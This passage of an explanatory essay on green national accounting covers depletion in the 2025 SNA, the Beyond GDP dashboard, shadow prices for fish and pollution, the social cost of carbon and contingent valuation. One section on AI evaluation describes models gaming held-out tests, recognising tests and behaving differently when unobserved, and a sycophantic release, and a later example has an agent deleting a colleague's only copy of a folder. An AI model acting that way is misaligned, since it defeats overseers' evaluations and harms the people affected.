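European accounts have lasted longer. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes natural capital accounts. EU law has required member countries to report environmental accounts since 2011, beginning with air emissions, materials and environmental taxes, and a 2024 amendment added forests and ecosystems. A legal duty makes the accounts harder to cancel, but it doesn't ensure that finance ministers use them.

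The usual complaint is that few satellite accounts have changed anything. According to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, earlier alternatives to GDP have had "limited political traction". The United Nations University similarly finds that international indicators are so numerous and hard to combine that they often "fail to steer decision-making".

The expert group gives several reasons why governments keep relying on GDP. GDP is a single familiar number, laws and financial rules refer to it, and politicians have little to gain by switching to something more complicated. It is also published every quarter, while several of the alternatives are two to four years out of date. A three-year-old figure for forest condition is of little use to a government facing an election soon.

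According to the group, alternative measures last when governments build them into budgets and everyday administration. Its examples include a yearly well-being report to the Dutch parliament, well-being budgets in Ireland and New Zealand, and the British Treasury's Green Book, a guide to judging public spending. Most of these examples concern well-being in general, not natural capital. They show that officials have adopted the measures, but they don't prove that governments spent money differently as a result. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar decisions made with and without the accounts, as the pollution studies did with monitors.

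The UN Statistical Commission welcomed the use of ecosystem accounts as the method behind several headline indicators for the Kunming-Montreal agreement on biodiversity. Governments will therefore use some figures from these accounts to judge progress towards goals they have accepted. This gives them a stronger reason to pay attention to the figures, but also a reason to want favourable ones.

The clearest effect of satellite accounts so far is on the national accounts themselves.

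### Depletion becomes a cost

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook behind GDP, treats depletion as a cost of production. It took its definition of depletion from the 2012 SEEA Central Framework "with minimal change", according to the UN Statistics Division's *Consistency with the 2025 SNA update issues* (2025). Statisticians had argued for years about how to record depletion before they settled on a method in the satellite system, so they already had a definition when they revised the core accounts.

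Depletion is the amount people extract beyond what grows back, valued at what the resource is worth before it is extracted. Suppose a fish stock naturally adds 100 tonnes in a year and boats catch 130, so depletion is 30 tonnes. If a tonne of fish still in the water is worth $1,000 after subtracting the cost of catching it, the accounts deduct $30,000. If the boats catch only 80 tonnes, the stock ends up 20 tonnes larger, and the accounts add $20,000.

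The deduction lowers net domestic product (NDP), not GDP:

NDP = GDP − depreciation − depletion

Under the new rule, a new oil field adds to the national balance sheet but not to NDP. Repetto and colleagues' accounts for Indonesia instead counted additions to oil reserves as income. The new rule avoids the jumps in income this caused, but a country that finds as much oil as it pumps still records depletion, as if its reserves were shrinking.

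The new rules also divide the value of a resource between its legal owner, often a government, and the company that extracts it. The old rules assigned all of it to the legal owner. Voters could now see how much of their country's oil wealth the government has handed to private companies.

NDP is about 10% to 20% lower than GDP in the average country, according to the IMF's *GDP in the Future* (2024), and the gap could exceed 30% in countries that depend heavily on mining. Most of the gap is usually depreciation. Deducting nonrenewable resources will make little difference outside mining and oil economies, according to an article from the business group EACCNY.

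Even a large gap may not change the growth rate. If NDP is always 15% below GDP, the two grow at the same speed, and they diverge only when costs take a larger or smaller share of output. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 103 while depletion rises from 5 to 7:

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 103 | 3% |
| Depreciation | 10 | 10.3 | 3% |
| Depletion | 5 | 7 | 40% |
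| NDP | 85 | 85.7 | 0.8% |

Growth in net domestic product (NDP) is most useful as a warning that depletion is speeding up. If a country has used up the same large share of its resources every year for decades, the depletion would show in the level of NDP but not in its growth rate.

The UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) describes growth in net domestic product (NDP) as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", to be used alongside GDP growth. The commission adopted the new rulebook for national accounts in March 2025. Governments agreed to try to make the changes by 2029 or 2030, according to Climate Home's *Fossil fuel nations to see value of their economies shrink*.

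The UN Statistical Commission has no power to make governments follow its rules, and the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts calls the dates "only guidelines". The commission's *Report on the fifty-sixth session* (2025) notes that some governments worried about the resources they would need. According to the OECD's *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources*, statistics offices are expected to publish growth in both NDP and GDP. But they have published some form of net product for decades and journalists still report GDP, so a better definition of NDP may not change which measure journalists use.

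### What the new core still omits

The 2025 rulebook lists ecosystems as a class of asset but keeps them and the services they provide outside the core accounts. The price of forest land may reflect some of these services, but NDP would still omit most of the $3.75 million loss in water filtering in the example above.

The national accounts also leave out most of the atmosphere, but they count a permit to emit greenhouse gases as a financial asset on the balance sheet of the company that holds it.

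Statisticians are also revising the SEEA Central Framework and expect to finish in 2028. The UN Statistics Division's list of topics for the revision includes treating the atmosphere as an asset. If statisticians agree to this, the atmosphere would enter the satellite system before the core rules, as depletion did. Depletion took 13 years to get from the 2012 framework into the core rules, and countries will need several more years to apply them.

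### Thirty-one indicators or one number

In its May 2026 report, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP left GDP unchanged and proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to go with it. Five deal with the environment: greenhouse gas emissions, the state of biodiversity, fine particles in city air, access to safe drinking water, and natural assets measured with SEEA. The rest cover topics such as health, income, loneliness, inequality and trust.

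The group included emissions and biodiversity separately from wealth to avoid a "sustainability mirage", in which gains in produced or human capital hide the loss of nature. This concern recalls the dispute over weak and strong sustainability. A dashboard lists roads and fish stocks on separate lines, so new roads can't offset the loss of fish.

Several of those lines still have missing or outdated data. Only about 44% of countries have data on natural assets. The biodiversity index covers 1970 to 2014. When the group checked in early 2026, the latest figures for particles in city air were from 2019.

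A dashboard also can't show whether a country is better off overall when incomes rise and the air gets worse. The group thought a headline number could help, but its members couldn't agree on one. They offered two illustrations. One adjusts household income for inequality, and the other also lowers the score if a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the world median, in health, environmental quality or other areas.

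The second kind of index is a single number, so higher income can hide dirty air. Suppose a country has an income of $20,000 per person and loses 10% of its score for dirty air, leaving $18,000. It can return to $20,000 by cleaning the air, or by raising incomes 11% and leaving the air as it is. A country whose air already meets the benchmark gains nothing from cleaning it further. American counties with readings far below the legal limit seem to have responded to a similar incentive, since Zou found no extra effort there on monitored days.

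A larger penalty for dirty air would make it harder for higher income to offset the pollution, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty. The group would like to base such weights on people's preferences, and notes that researchers haven't yet worked them out for many parts of well-being. Without a headline number, a minister with 31 indicators and one budget still has to decide which indicators matter most, and may not disclose that decision.

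UN members have yet to agree on how many headline numbers to use, if any. More than 160 governments and organizations submitted views in the summer of 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), some wanted no headline number, others wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. At a UN event in July, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme suggested that a single index could come later, IISD reported. The process resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, starting with consultations, to be followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

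### Measures that AI developers report but don't train on

AI developers have their own version of satellite accounts. They publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in tests, and some also let outside evaluators run tests. Many of these tests are held-out measures, meaning the developer reports the results but doesn't train the model to improve them. As with a satellite account, the objective doesn't change, but readers learn something about what it omits.

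Such a measure has no effect if everyone ignores it. OpenAI released its sycophantic update despite some expert testers' doubts, and said afterwards that it would block releases over problems like this, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. China's river monitoring stations made no apparent difference to nearby factories until their readings began to affect officials' careers.

Rewarding the measure creates the opposite risk. Officials may misreport it, as they did with air pollution in Chinese cities, and an AI model may learn to do well on a test without learning the behavior the test was meant to detect. Anthropic's researchers needed a separate set of audits, kept out of the training, to tell that training Claude on test-like dilemmas hadn't improved its behavior more broadly.

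Between these two, a developer can use a held-out measure to decide whether to release a model. The model never learns from the score, but a bad score can block its release. This puts some pressure on the measure, though much less than training does. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5% of situations, and tests each version in 100 situations. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will misbehave in only about two of them on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the model will look more than twice as safe as it is. Testing that version again in new situations would give a result close to 5%.

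The economic record suggests that neglect is a greater danger than gaming for satellite accounts, because few people's careers depend on them. The reverse is probably true for AI tests, because a developer can turn a test score into a training reward much faster than a government can change how it promotes officials. Developers may be tempted to do this when a model scores badly just before release.

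Keeping a test out of training also works only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The EPA could partly fix a similar problem by keeping its monitoring calendar secret. AI developers have a harder task because every test is part of the model's input, and recent models are better at recognizing tests.

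## How can a good without a market get a price?

A minister choosing between cleaner air and higher incomes needs to know roughly what one is worth in terms of the other. Satellite accounts can show how much dirtier the air has become, but nobody sells clean air, so it has no market price. Economists instead calculate a shadow price, which is the gain in the true objective from one more unit of a good, whether or not anyone trades it.

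### Dividing a hundred hectares

A town owns 100 hectares and has to divide them between farmland and wetland. With f hectares of farmland, it grows crops worth 40√f thousand dollars a year. With w hectares of wetland, it avoids flood damage worth 30√w thousand dollars a year, although nobody pays for this protection. The town wants to

maximize 40√f + 30√w, subject to f + w = 100

The usual method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is to charge each use λ (lambda) per hectare and find the charge at which the two uses together take up exactly 100 hectares. Each use expands until one more hectare adds only as much as it costs:

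20/√f = λ and 15/√w = λ

The solution is 64 hectares of farmland, 36 of wetland and a λ of 2.5, for a total value of $500,000 a year. Economists call λ the multiplier on the constraint, and it equals the value of relaxing that constraint by one unit. With 101 hectares, the best total would be about $502,500, so one more hectare is worth about $2,500 a year. That is also the shadow price of a hectare of wetland. (Some machine-learning methods use multipliers to enforce limits on a system's behavior.)

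Now suppose the town counts only crops. It farms all 100 hectares and gets $400,000 a year. The multiplier is 2, so the town values land at $2,000 a hectare and counts setting aside a hectare for wetland as a $2,000 loss. But the first hectare of wetland would prevent $30,000 of flood damage. Each multiplier is correct for its own objective, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed the town's mistake.

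### Pricing something that grows

A fish left in the sea this year affects catches for years to come, so its shadow price has to include future benefits. Economists usually count these at their present value, which gives less weight to a benefit the later it comes. Dasgupta and Mäler (2000), in *Net national product, wealth, and social well-being*, worked out how to do this for an economy that nobody runs perfectly. The shadow price of a stock is

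price = change in the present value of all current and future welfare ÷ change in the stock today

The price calculation uses what people would actually do with an extra unit of the good, given their laws, habits and knowledge. Dasgupta and Mäler call this behavior the economic program. Many older models of fisheries assumed ideal management instead, so their prices don't reflect how fisheries are actually managed.

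On the open lake described earlier, extra fish attract more boats until the catch only just covers the fleet's costs again, so nobody ends up with more profit. If only fishing profits count, the shadow price of a fish there is zero. The same fish would have a positive shadow price on a lake whose owner limited the fleet to 20 boats. A low shadow price can therefore mean that people are wasting a resource that could be valuable.

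These prices make wealth useful as a test of sustainability. If V is the present value of current and future welfare, then over a short period

change in V = (price of machines × change in machines) + (price of forest × change in forest) + …

with one term for every stock that matters. A country that adds $50 million worth of machines and loses 1,000 hectares of forest with a shadow price of $60,000 each is $10 million worse off. Hartwick's rule is the special case in which the sum is zero. If the forest's price covered only timber, at $20,000 a hectare, the same country would appear to be $30 million better off.

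The equation holds for small changes in an economy whose behavior depends only on its stocks, not on the date. If technology improves by itself, welfare can rise while every stock stays the same, so the sum needs another term. But the economy doesn't have to be well run. In *Evaluating Projects and Assessing Sustainable Development in Imperfect Economies*, Mäler, Dasgupta and Arrow (2003) show that the same prices can be used to judge a policy and to test sustainability, without assuming that the government optimizes on its citizens' behalf.

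Dasgupta and Mäler also concluded that net national product, properly defined, can help to evaluate policies but shouldn't be used to compare well-being over time or between countries. In *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, Dasgupta (2008) agreed that accountants should deduct depreciation at shadow prices, but still argued for wealth as the measure of welfare. The new national accounting rules instead favor growth in net domestic product. But a country's net product can rise by 3% in a year when its people consume more than all of it, which they can do only by running down their wealth or borrowing from abroad.

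### A formula for natural capital

Fenichel and Abbott (2014), in *Natural capital*, turned the definition into a formula that researchers can apply to a real stock:

price = (yearly benefit from one more unit + expected change in price) ÷ (discount rate − marginal net growth)

The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. Marginal net growth is how much one more unit of the stock changes its yearly growth, minus the additional amount people take because the stock is larger. For a fish stock, it can be negative because fish compete for food and people fish more when there are more fish.

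The formula comes from comparing two ways to hold wealth. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and rearranging gives

discount rate × price = yearly benefit + expected change in price + marginal net growth × price

The left side is what the fish's value would earn in a year if invested elsewhere. The right side is what the fish earns in the sea, through the benefit it provides, any rise in its price, and the additional fish it leads to. Fenichel and Abbott point out that the economist Dale Jorgenson used the same equation for machines in 1963, with wear and tear in place of negative growth.

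Suppose one more fish provides a benefit of $4 a year, nobody expects its price to change, the discount rate is 3% and marginal net growth is −2%. The price is 4 ÷ (0.03 + 0.02), or $80. Other rates give very different prices:

| Discount rate | Marginal net growth | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −2% | $80 |
| 1% | −2% | $133 |
| 3% | 0% | $133 |
| 3% | +2% | $400 |

A biologist's estimate of growth can therefore matter as much as an economist's choice of discount rate. If people expected the price to rise by $1 over the next year, the answer in the top row would be $100.

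The expected price change is the hardest part to estimate, because a good that has never had a price has no past prices to observe. Fenichel and Abbott represent the expected change as a flexible curve that depends on the size of the stock. They adjust the curve until the prices from the formula change at the rate the curve gives. Their method was off by an average of 0.007% on a textbook fishery where the right answer was known.

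### Reef fish in the Gulf of Mexico

Fenichel and Abbott applied the formula to Gulf of Mexico reef fish, a group of 62 species that American regulators manage together, including red snapper and several groupers. During the period they studied, before 2007, regulators restricted fishing seasons, areas and catches per trip, but the main stocks were still overfished. In their model, the stock was at 24% of the level it would reach without fishing. They used existing estimates of how fast the fish reproduce and how much more crews fish when fish are plentiful.

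One more pound of live fish in the sea was worth $3.08 at a 2% discount rate and $2.54 at 7%, a surprisingly small drop. The figures imply that an extra pound brought in about 73 cents in its first year. It also added about 20% through natural growth but drew enough extra fishing to remove about 42%, so marginal net growth was about −22%. Because so much of the benefit came in the first few years, the discount rate had little effect on the value.

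A common shortcut divides the yearly benefit by the discount rate, ignoring growth and price changes. The table compares this shortcut with the full formula at a 2% discount rate, at the actual stock and at half that stock.

| Method | Price per pound, actual stock | Price per pound, half the stock | Value of all the fish, actual stock | Value of all the fish, half the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
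| Full formula | $3.08 | $4.11 | $266 million | $177 million |
| Formula without price changes | $3.08 | $9.98 | $266 million | $431 million |
| Yearly benefit ÷ discount rate | $36.55 | $18.94 | $3,156 million | $818 million |

The shortcut gives a price almost twelve times too high, and that price falls as fish become scarcer. Leaving out only the price changes causes no error at the actual stock, where the price is steady. But at half that stock, it makes the remaining fish look more valuable than the original stock, so a country using this method would record the loss of half its fish as a gain in wealth.

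The $3.08 covers only the profits of fishing crews. Fenichel and Abbott treat it as a lower bound because it leaves out what the fish are worth to anglers, to diners who would have paid more, and to anyone who cares about the reef. The $3.08 is also the price of one more pound, and the last fish in the Gulf would be worth much more. At the same discount rate, they estimate the present value of all future profits from the fishery at $1.24 billion, several times the value of the stock at $3.08 a pound.

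In 2007, regulators gave crews tradable shares of the red snapper catch. The shares sold for the equivalent of $8.73 a pound that year and $25 in 2011. These prices aren't directly comparable with the $3.08 for reef fish, because red snapper is one of the more valuable species. ASU News' *Study measures nature's wealth for more sustainable planet* reports that the price of reef fish jumped from about $3 to almost $9, which seems to mix the reef fish price with the red snapper price. Still, Fenichel and Abbott expect better management to raise the price of a fish, for the same reason that a fish is worth more in the owner's lake than in the open one.

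They also used shadow prices to test a policy before anyone tried it. In their simulation, a rule that made fishing gear 10% less productive reduced welfare if crews fished as much as before. If crews fished less in response, current profits fell, but the growth in the fish stock was worth more than the lost profits. Someone who looked only at that year's profits would have rejected the rule in both cases.

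### Industries that do more damage than they add in value

Pollution also has a shadow price, but it is the harm done by one more ton. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, calculated this harm for six air pollutants in 2002. Their model tracks how emissions spread in the wind, react in the air and reach people, crops and buildings. They first estimated the country's total damage. Then they added one ton of one pollutant at one source, ran the model again and took the change in damage as the price of that ton. Repeating this for every pollutant at each of 10,000 sources gave them 60,000 prices.

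Multiplying each price by the tons emitted gave total damage of $184 billion for the year. Most of this damage consists of early deaths, so it would never appear in GDP, unlike the loss of fish to the tannery's waste.

In seven industries, the damage was clearly greater than the value added (sales minus purchased inputs). These results depend heavily on the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $6 million. Muller and colleagues used that figure and also tried $2 million.

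| Industry | Damage ÷ value added, $6 million per life | Damage ÷ value added, $2 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Burning solid waste | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Oil-fired power | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Sewage treatment | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Coal-fired power | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Marinas | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Only three of the seven stay above 1 at the lower value. Other assumptions raise the figures. Muller and colleagues gave less weight to the deaths of older people, who have fewer years left to lose. Counting every death equally raises the ratio for coal to 5.6. The ranking of industries hardly changes under any of these assumptions, so the study is much better evidence of which industries do the most damage for their size than of whether a particular industry does more harm than good.

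Muller and colleagues warn that a ratio above 1 doesn't mean the country should close an industry. Sewage plants, for example, prevent water pollution that the study didn't count. And if power companies had to pay for the damage, they would cut emissions and charge more for electricity. Creating a market doesn't guarantee the right price. Coal plants already needed permits to emit sulphur dioxide, but for most plants the market price of a permit was below the damage from another ton because the government had issued too many permits. Muller and colleagues estimate that the right number of permits would have cut the yearly damage by about $30 billion.

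According to *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy*, air pollution damage fell from about 30% of American output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. Before the Clean Air Act of 1970, GDP grew faster than output minus pollution damage. Afterwards GDP grew more slowly than this adjusted measure, so for most of the past half century it has understated progress by leaving out the decline in pollution damage.

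### The social cost of carbon

Muller and colleagues also priced carbon dioxide from power plants at about $7 a ton. In 2023, the EPA priced carbon dioxide at $190 a ton. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Researchers project population, income and emissions, use a climate model to estimate the resulting warming, and estimate the damage in each future year. Then they add a small pulse of emissions, repeat the calculation and discount the additional damage to the present.

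As with fish, the price depends on what people do next. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of DICE, a well-known climate-economy model, gives a price of $66 a ton if current policies continue. The price falls to $50 if governments choose the policies that score best in the model, because another ton does less harm in a less damaged world.

The American government began to use such figures regularly after a court ruling in 2008. The Department of Transportation had set a fuel economy standard without counting the benefit of lower emissions. The court sent the rule back, noting that although estimates varied, "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". Official values have since changed a great deal:

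| Period | Value per ton of carbon dioxide | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7 | 3% to 7% | United States |
| Biden administration, 2021 | $51 | 3% | Whole world |
| EPA, 2023 | $190 | 2% | Whole world |
| Since May 2025 | No official value | – | – |

(The figures for 2017 to 2021 come from *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024).)

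The discount rate has a large effect because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 today at a rate of 2%, $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) values a ton emitted in 2020 at $120 with a starting rate of 2.5% and $340 with a starting rate of 1.5%.

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) built one of the three damage models that the EPA averaged. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, they break down why their estimate is higher than an older one. An older version of DICE gave $44. Better projections and climate science raised this to $59, newer research on damage raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it to $185. They attribute 74% of the increase to the discount rate. That share depends partly on the order of the steps,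 since a lower rate adds more dollars when the damage is already large. The discount rate still matters most in proportional terms, because lowering it more than doubled the estimate, while each of the first two steps raised it by roughly a third.

Rennert and colleagues chose a 2% discount rate because interest rates had fallen over recent decades and because the academic economists surveyed tended to favour a rate near 2%. Interest rates show how people trade off their own present and future spending, but they can't be used to decide how much people today should care about strangers in 2200, because that is a question about values.

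The estimate also covers only the harms that the models count. Of the $185, deaths from heat and cold account for $90, farming for $84 and rising seas for only $2, with energy use making up the rest. The EPA acknowledges in its report that its own estimates leave out most effects of changing rainfall, ocean acidification and the risk of passing a tipping point, and that this amounts to valuing them at zero. The estimate therefore has the same fault as a proxy objective, though readers of the report can find out what is missing.

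In May 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions, except in the rare cases where the law requires it. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, argued that such figures are too uncertain and mislead the public when officials weigh them against more concrete costs. The uncertainties listed in the memo include the discount rate, future economic growth and whether emissions are changing the climate at all.

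The price is uncertain. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* reports values from $26 to $1,800 a ton, depending on the discount rate, the damage estimates and future warming. But a cost-benefit analysis that leaves the damage out in effect prices it at zero, well below even the lowest of these values. Showing a wide range would have addressed Clark's concern without this error.

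When the EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it estimated savings of $1.3 trillion and costs of almost $1.5 trillion, without counting harm to the climate or public health, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. Costs therefore exceeded savings in the agency's main estimate even with carbon priced at zero, although some of its alternative assumptions, such as cheaper fuel, gave a net saving. Some states may keep using a carbon price. Virginia's new energy plan includes language on the social cost of carbon, as Pope (2026) reported in October in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

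### What the calculation needs

To calculate a shadow price, someone needs a list of what matters, a forecast of how the stock and the people using it will respond to one more unit, and a welfare function, which is a rule for how much each outcome is worth relative to the others. Better science can improve the forecast and add to the list. Scientists can measure how much flooding a hectare of wetland prevents, but not how many dollars' worth of crops the town should give up to keep a house dry.

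An incomplete objective omits the part of the welfare function that values the unmeasured good. An AI agent freeing up space on a shared drive may know that a colleague's folder exists and correctly predict that deleting it will destroy the only copy. If its objective counts only free space, it will calculate a negative shadow price for the folder, because the folder takes up room. A more capable agent with the same objective would calculate this price more accurately, but the price would still leave out the folder's value to the colleague.

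Economists don't have society's welfare function either, so they estimate parts of it from market prices, the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and surveys that ask people what they would pay for things nobody sells.

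## Why do valuations of nature disagree?

Two estimates of the harm from a single oil spill can differ by a factor of several hundred. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) recounts that one team of economists valued the lost recreation at $4 million, while a survey funded by the state of Alaska put the American public's loss at about $3 billion. Both figures could be correct, because they measure different losses. The first team counted trips that people didn't take. The second team, which Carson led, asked Americans what they would pay to prevent another such spill, whether or not they ever planned to visit Alaska.

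### $33 trillion a year

In the best-known valuation, *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1997) divided the Earth's surface into 16 types, such as estuaries and tropical forest, and listed 17 services that nature provides. They took yearly values per hectare mostly from earlier studies and multiplied them by area. Estuaries came to $22,832 a hectare and open ocean to only $252, but there is so much ocean that it contributed $8.4 trillion. The total was $33 trillion a year, with a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion. About half came from one service, nutrient cycling.

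The economist Michael Toman replied to Costanza and colleagues in *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services* (1998), and is remembered for calling their figure "a serious underestimate of infinity". Nobody can live without air or soil, so no sum of money could make up for losing them entirely. Costanza and colleagues had conceded in their paper that the total is in one sense infinite.

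Toman objected to the mistake of valuing the whole of something at the price of a small change. In the earlier example of the town with 100 hectares, 36 hectares of wetland prevent $180,000 of flood damage a year, and one more hectare would be worth about $2,500. Multiplying that price by 36 gives $90,000, half the true total, because the first hectares are worth far more than the last. The town could survive without its wetland, so the error is limited. For something people can't live without, the value of another unit rises without limit as the last units disappear, and we can't tell how fast from today's price.

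Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1998), in *The value of ecosystem services*, answered that national accountants also value farming at price times quantity, although there would be no economy without food. This defends the method well, but it also limits what the result can mean, because few people would take farming's share of GDP as a measure of what food is worth to humanity.

They also answered the economist Robert Ayres, who argued that nature's services couldn't be worth more than gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. Their 1997 paper put world GNP at $18 trillion. (They later found that they had used a 1987 figure by mistake, and that the 1994 figure was about $25 trillion.) In their reply, they imagined two identical planets, except that people pay for nature's services on only one of them. Where people don't pay, GNP leaves out most of these services, so their value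 can exceed it. Where people do pay, someone receives the payments, so total income is higher too.

That answers Ayres, but it doesn't make the total useful, since no government has to choose between keeping the biosphere and losing it. One of the ecologists and economists who wrote a joint response in *Science* argued in Times Higher Education that valuation should focus on the predicted effects of particular policies. *Putting a Price Tag on Nature*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on ecosystem services, similarly criticizes several estimates for having no stated alternative to compare with the present, but praises a pollination estimate that compares crop yields with and without animal pollinators. Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014) later called the $33 trillion figure a crude underestimate, but a larger total would be open to the same objection.

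### Asking people what they would pay

Many people value a wild coast they never expect to see. Economists call this passive-use value. It is hard to measure because it has almost no effect on what people buy or where they travel. The main way to estimate it is contingent valuation, a survey in which people state what they would pay for a good, or vote on whether to pay a given amount.

The Exxon Valdez questionnaire, which had 39 pages plus maps, photographs and cards, described a plan to prevent another spill. Alaska shared the results with Exxon, which settled for about $3 billion. The Coast Guard later adopted a version of the plan, and by 2012 its escort tugs had taken control of tankers in trouble four times.

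Exxon had sponsored research that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel of experts to judge the method. Its chairmen were Kenneth Arrow, who proved the voting theorem, and Robert Solow, who defended weak sustainability.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several reasons for caution. In Montana, for example, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers, and asked another group for the money. More people said they would give than gave, though the amounts were similar among those who agreed. The panel accepted the method on strict conditions, including these:

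- Interviewers should question a random sample of people, preferably in person.
- The main question should be a vote on a fixed payment. If people can name any sum, they can exaggerate at no cost to make a point.
- Interviewers should remind people of similar places that are undamaged, and of other things they could do with the money.
- When the right choice of design is unclear, researchers should choose the one that gives a lower value.
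- The answers should respond to the size of the harm.

A survey that met these conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process", with both sides free to argue over the figure.

### 2,000 birds or 200,000

The last condition was a response to an experiment Exxon had funded. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. The questionnaires described a plan to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl were dying. The three versions differed only in the number of birds the covers would save each year.

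| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

When a survey asked about saving a hundred times as many birds, the average amount people said they would pay rose by $8, which was not statistically significant. Critics of contingent valuation think that such answers measure the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. If so, dividing the payment by the number of birds doesn't give the price of a bird.

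Carson replies that the questionnaire also described the number of birds as a share of the population, using "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Many ecologists would also see little difference between these shares. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment with 1% and 10% of the population, people were willing to pay significantly more for the larger share.

This is a good explanation of the bird results, but it doesn't cover the second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, on oil spills. People would pay no more to reduce the harm from all spills than from small spills alone. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. When the questionnaire proposed a payment of $1,000, 34% of people agreed, but only 3% named a figure that high when they could choose their own. The study didn't use the long interviews that the NOAA panel later recommended,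 but this result still raises doubts about the panel's preferred format, a vote on a fixed payment.

Twenty years later, the economist Jerry Hausman, who had also worked for Exxon on the case, thought the method was beyond repair. In *Contingent Valuation*, published in the same journal issue as Carson's article, Hausman (2012) argued that people are often "inventing their answers on the fly". He wanted public decisions to give such surveys no weight until researchers solved the surveys' long-standing problems, and to rely instead on legislators or on expert estimates of the cost of repairing the damage. Restoration costs are easier to check, but they don't show whether the restoration is worth paying for.

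Carson found 30 survey experiments in which people said they would pay more for a larger good. In two of the most careful, on pollution off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger good. These results refute the claim that respondents to such surveys always ignore scope, meaning the size of the good. But a survey passes a scope test if the answers rise by any detectable amount, and economic theory rarely predicts how large the rise should be.

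The evidence on exaggeration is also mixed. In experiments, people asked a hypothetical question typically said they would pay about 35% more than others paid when the money was real. But when Carson and colleagues compared surveys with estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish, the survey values were about 11% lower on average. That is reassuring for fishing trips, but researchers can't make the same comparison for passive-use value, because there is no behaviour to compare with. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) disputed Hausman's reading of the evidence in *From Hopeless to Curious*, but didn't claim that the debate was over.

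### A vote on the Gulf of Mexico

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which a BP well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, led to a much more careful survey. Economists working for the government spent over three years designing it. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes, and 3,656 people completed the survey. Respondents voted on whether to pay a one-time tax for a program that would prevent the damage from another such spill. The tax amount varied at random.

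Some people read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation. Others read about those injuries and also about injuries to dolphins, corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| Tax | Voted yes, smaller set of injuries | Voted yes, larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

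Support fell as the tax rose, and was higher for the larger set at every price. To get a cautious average from these votes, assume that nobody would pay more than the highest amount on the list that they would accept. For the larger set, 57.7% would pay the first $15, 48.8% would pay the next $50, and so on:

0.577 × 15 + 0.488 × 50 + 0.380 × 70 + 0.346 × 130 + 0.281 × 170 ≈ $152

The economists estimated $153 per household, or $17.2 billion across 112.6 million households. Their estimate for the smaller set was $136. The $17 gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, so the averages alone are only moderate evidence that people responded to scope, but formal tests on the votes also supported this.

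A majority would have voted against paying $65, even though people were willing to pay $153 on average. The average is higher because more than a quarter of people would pay $435. Cost-benefit analysis uses the average because it adds up everyone's gains and losses, while a referendum gives each person one vote regardless of how much they care. The same answers can therefore support a $17.2 billion program in a cost-benefit analysis even if a majority would vote against the tax needed to pay for it.

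BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The negotiations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the survey mattered.

### Two correct values for the same water

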